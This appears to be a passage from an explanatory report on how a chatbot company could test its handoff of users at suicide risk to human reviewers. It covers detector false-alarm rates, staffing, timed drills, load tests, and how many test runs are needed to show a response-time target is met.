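| 0.2% | 200 | 33% | 2.1 |
| 0.65% | 647 | 13% | 5.2 |
| 2.3% | 2,298 | 4% | 16.7 |

Eight reviewers can handle 1,152 cases a day. At the highest rate, the detector would send them 2,398, so the backlog would grow by more than 1,200 a day, and users in real danger would have to wait in it. With eight reviewers, a stricter setting that cut false alarms to 647 but missed five of the 100 users in danger would be better, because the other 95 could get a prompt reply. Twenty reviewers could handle the cases from the more sensitive setting, which would catch all 100. The company should therefore choose the setting and the number of reviewers together.

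The real rate may lie outside this range. Everyday chats about recipes would presumably cause fewer false alarms than conversations from a crisis test, but the 309 conversations did not include borderline cases, which are the hardest to judge.

The choice of AI model also affects how many cases people have to review. *aipsy-judge* (2026) compared how three models flagged crises in the same 3,000 items. Claude flagged 16.2 per cent, Gemini 12.0 per cent and GPT-5 10.7 per cent. A company using Claude would have had about 50 per cent more cases to review than one using GPT-5. The models agreed on most items, so the difference came mainly from a small number of doubtful ones.

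A second check can reduce false alarms. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how the mental health chatbot Ash uses a fast filter to flag any message that might be relevant, then a slower AI model to check the flagged messages. The second check takes time and can miss genuine cases. If the filter catches 99 per cent of genuine cases and the second model confirms 97 per cent of those, the two together catch 96 per cent.

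### A test plan for the whole handoff

Suppose the company promises that 95 per cent of users at risk will receive a message from a reviewer within ten minutes of the first warning sign, a time limit assumed for this example. The chatbot stops when the software flags a conversation. If no reviewer has written after ten minutes, the chatbot stays paused and the app offers to connect the user directly to a crisis line.

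Some parts of the plan below are established practice in other fields or in chatbot research. Others are inferences from the cases in earlier sections, and companies would need to test them.

| Part of the plan | Established practice | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Recording times | Sona's clinicians had to document every attempt at contact | Counting a missing time as a failure |
| Simulated users | Researchers already use them to score chatbots' replies | Starting the clock at a fixed sentence |
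| Load tests | Robotaxi companies use simulations and dry runs to test incident plans | Sending a surge of cases to chatbot reviewers |
| Unannounced drills | Nuclear plants time a crew under realistic conditions | Drills for chatbot reviewers at night |
| Loss of staff or network | Nuclear plants test the smallest permitted shift | Cutting off the reviewers' alerts |
| Live monitoring | Ash's makers audited real conversations | Tracing every case back to its first sign |

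#### Recording every stage

The company needs to record a time for each stage, using synchronised clocks. The table shows the log of an imagined drill early on a Sunday morning.

| Event | Where the time comes from | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated user sends the first warning sign | Script | 03:10:00 |
| Software flags the conversation | Detector | 03:12:30 |
| Chatbot stops replying | Chat server | 03:12:31 |
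| Alert reaches the reviewers' queue | Queue | 03:12:35 |
| Reviewer opens the case | Queue | 03:16:20 |
| Reviewer decides what to do | Queue | 03:18:50 |
| Reviewer's message appears on the user's screen | User's app | 03:19:40 |

The handoff took 9 minutes and 40 seconds, 20 seconds under the limit. If the company had timed only the reviewers, starting from the alert, it would have recorded 7 minutes and 5 seconds. The final timestamp should come from the user's app, not the company's server, because a message can leave the server and never arrive.

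If a time is missing, the company should count the handoff as late until it can show otherwise. Leaving such cases out would reward poor record-keeping, and the missing cases could easily be the slowest. In live use, the company should also record whether the user answers, because a message doesn't help if the user never reads it.

#### Simulated users with a known starting point

To time detection, testers must know which message should have triggered it, but clinicians can't reliably identify that message afterwards. *DistressBench* reports that clinical safety labels for individual turns were unreliable. In the study by Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues, four experts agreed only moderately when they sorted single messages by type of crisis.

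Fixing the starting point in advance is easier. A panel of clinicians could write sentences that serve as warning signs and keep only those that nearly all members agree should bring in a person. An AI would then play the user, sending a chosen sentence word for word at a set point and improvising the rest of the conversation. If the service needs two statements to trigger a pause, as it would under AB 1988, the clock should still start at the first.

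Testers should check each transcript before counting it, since AI-played users don't always follow instructions. In the study by Bentley and colleagues, clinicians who read the conversations rated the user's suicide risk at the intended level 72 per cent of the time, but their rating of how openly the user spoke matched the intended level only 37 per cent of the time.

The set should include the situations in which chatbots are known to fail:

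- a veiled remark with no mention of suicide
- a request for help with a farewell note
- a user who makes a clear statement and then takes it back
- a warning sign that comes after 200 ordinary messages
- a user who is sad or angry but in no danger

Some test accounts should be new and others several weeks old, because the dispute over ChatGPT's parental alerts was about whether the alerts work on a new account.

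#### Load tests

The company can start by sending thousands of simulated conversations through the software at once, with no reviewers involved. This shows whether the detector slows down or drops alerts when it is busy.

The next test sends cases to the reviewers faster than usual. At the middle false-alarm rate, about 31 cases arrive each hour, and the staffing formula for crisis lines gives an average wait of 42 seconds with eight reviewers. If cases arrived at twice that rate for two hours, about 28 would be waiting at the end, and the next user would wait around 36 minutes. The company should test whether waits actually grow this long, since reviewers under pressure may work faster, read less carefully or skip their breaks.

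Crisis Text Line received four times its usual volume around the 2016 election, so a test at double the normal load is not extreme. To avoid delaying real users, the company could call in an extra team for the test and give it only simulated cases.

#### Unannounced drills

A simulated user opens the public app at a random time, and the case joins the ordinary queue. The reviewers have agreed to take part in drills but don't know which cases are drills. A controller watches and blocks any call to the police or to a user's contacts. After the reviewer's message arrives, the controller tells the reviewer that the case was a drill.

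Drills should take place at night and at weekends as well as during the day. In July, Sona's clinicians were on duty 24 hours a day but only five days a week, and 8 of the 50 alerts from conversations came at the weekend. Drills held only on weekdays would not have shown how the handoff worked for those 8 alerts.

#### Losing staff or the network

If two of the eight reviewers went home ill, the average wait would rise from 42 seconds to about 8 minutes, according to the same formula. Many users would then not get a reply within the ten-minute limit, even though the work keeps only 5.2 people busy. A drill with six reviewers would show whether the supervisor notices the shortage and how long it takes to bring in somebody else.

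The company should also switch off parts of the system, one at a time. Sona's alerts went to a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Switching off such a channel would show whether alerts reach the reviewers by another route. If the detector fails, the chatbot may keep talking to users with no monitoring, which is probably the most dangerous fault because everything looks normal. The test should check that the chatbot shows crisis information and that someone gets a warning within about a minute.

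Any backup team should regularly handle real cases, as the Veterans Crisis Line's contract required.

#### After the launch

The company should repeat the tests with simulated users whenever it changes the model or the detector. It also needs to check real conversations for missed signs. Stamatis and colleagues, most of whom work for Ash's maker, had an AI judge look for suicidal thoughts and self-harm in 20,000 conversations from users who had agreed to this. Psychologists then read conversations that the judge had flagged and the safety software had not. They found no missed suicide risk, but three mentions of self-harm had not led to crisis information, or 0.38 per cent of the conversations the judge had flagged.

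This is encouraging, but no person read the conversations that both the judge and the software had cleared, so the true number of misses could be higher. Reading conversations at random would find few of them. If one conversation in 1,000 involves a user at risk and the software misses 5 per cent of those, a reviewer would need to read about 20,000 conversations to find one miss.

Working backward from known cases is much more efficient. Whenever a reviewer confirms that a user is in danger, a second reviewer can read the earlier conversation and mark the first warning sign. The time between that sign and the alert is the detection delay. In a similar check by Glasner and colleagues, clinicians reviewed the conversations of people who had triggered an alert and found no missed cases. This method leaves out users the software never flags, so the company should also investigate every death,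 injury and complaint it learns of.

### How many runs are enough?

If the company meets its limit in 95 per cent of handoffs, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is 0.95 to the power *n*. This chance falls below 5 per cent at 59 tests, so 59 tests without a failure show with 95 per cent confidence that the company meets the limit at least 95 per cent of the time. To show the same for 99 per cent of handoffs, it needs 299 tests without a failure, as in the driving experiments.

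A company can also plan for a few failures if it runs more tests.

| Failures allowed | Tests needed to show 95% | Tests needed to show 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

The number of tests and the number of failures allowed must be fixed in advance. Otherwise the company can keep testing until it passes. A service that meets the limit exactly 95 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 59 tests in a set, but a 39 per cent chance of doing so at least once if it can repeat the set ten times.

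The shortest test is also hard for good services to pass. A company that meets its limit 97 per cent of the time has only a 17 per cent chance of completing 59 drills without a failure. Allowing one or two failures improves that chance without lowering the standard, but requires more drills.

The arithmetic works only if the tests are independent, meaning that knowing one result doesn't help predict the next. If the company runs 59 drills in one night with the same two reviewers, one tired reviewer or one slow server could affect them all. Using the same sentence 59 times would mostly test whether the detector recognises that sentence. The company should therefore vary the days, reviewers and warning signs.

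Results from drills on the same shift will still be somewhat alike. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of drills by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of drills per shift and *ρ* measures how alike their results are, from 0 to 1. With ten drills per shift and a *ρ* of 0.2, 60 drills count as only about 21 independent ones. The company would need about 165 drills, spread over 17 shifts, to match 59 independent tests. The formula is approximate, and the company would have to estimate *ρ* from its own results. Running one drill per shift would make this adjustment unnecessary.

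To promise that it meets its limit 95 per cent of the time at night, a company needs 59 drills at night, not just 59 overall. If a quarter of 59 drills take place between midnight and six in the morning, that is about 15. Even if all 15 succeed, they show only that the company meets its limit at least 82 per cent of the time during those hours.

### Objections to the plan

A company's chatbot could pass every simulated test and still miss warning signs in the way its own users talk, because simulated users may not talk like people in crisis. In the study by Bentley and colleagues, clinicians typically rated the way simulated users communicated as only somewhat realistic. Ash also failed far more often in published tests than in real use, but at least part of that gap arose because Stamatis and colleagues ran the tests without its separate safety software.

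Data from real conversations can make simulated users more realistic. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised patterns from such conversations for this purpose, according to Axios. Realism matters less when timing the human reviewers, as long as they can't tell a drill from a real case. The results are most useful when the company fails, because a company that can't reply to a simulated user within ten minutes probably can't reply to a real one either. A pass still needs checking against live records.

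Simulated users also can't show how a real person would react to a reviewer. Glasner and colleagues interviewed seven participants who had triggered an alert. The participants appreciated the contact, but several were surprised that a person had got in touch, and one suggested that the app display the expected wait. The company could test such a message with volunteers who have been through a crisis and are now well.

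Drills are also a burden on reviewers, who already spend their shifts reading about suicide. At a large service with the middle false-alarm rate, 165 ten-minute drills would add about 0.25 per cent to the reviewers' workload over three months. At a service with one case an hour, they would add nearly 8 per cent. The emotional strain is harder to estimate. A drill may upset a reviewer who believes it is real, or make reviewers suspect that real cases are drills. The company can reduce this strain by telling reviewers the truth straight after each drill, letting them opt out for a while and not using the results to punish individuals.

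The most serious objection is that a drill could delay help for someone in real danger. The controller should cancel a drill as soon as a real user would have to wait because of it. But these cancellations would remove the busiest moments from the results and make the service look faster than it is. For those moments, the company should use the recorded waits of real users, since those are what the drill was meant to estimate.

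Test contacts to a crisis line need even more care, because the line's counsellors don't work for the chatbot company and its callers gain nothing from the test. Most drills can stop when the app requests the connection, or can use a dummy number. The company could arrange a few complete tests with the line at quiet times to check that the connection works. Those tests can't measure how long a user would wait on a busy night, so the company would have to get that figure from the line's records.
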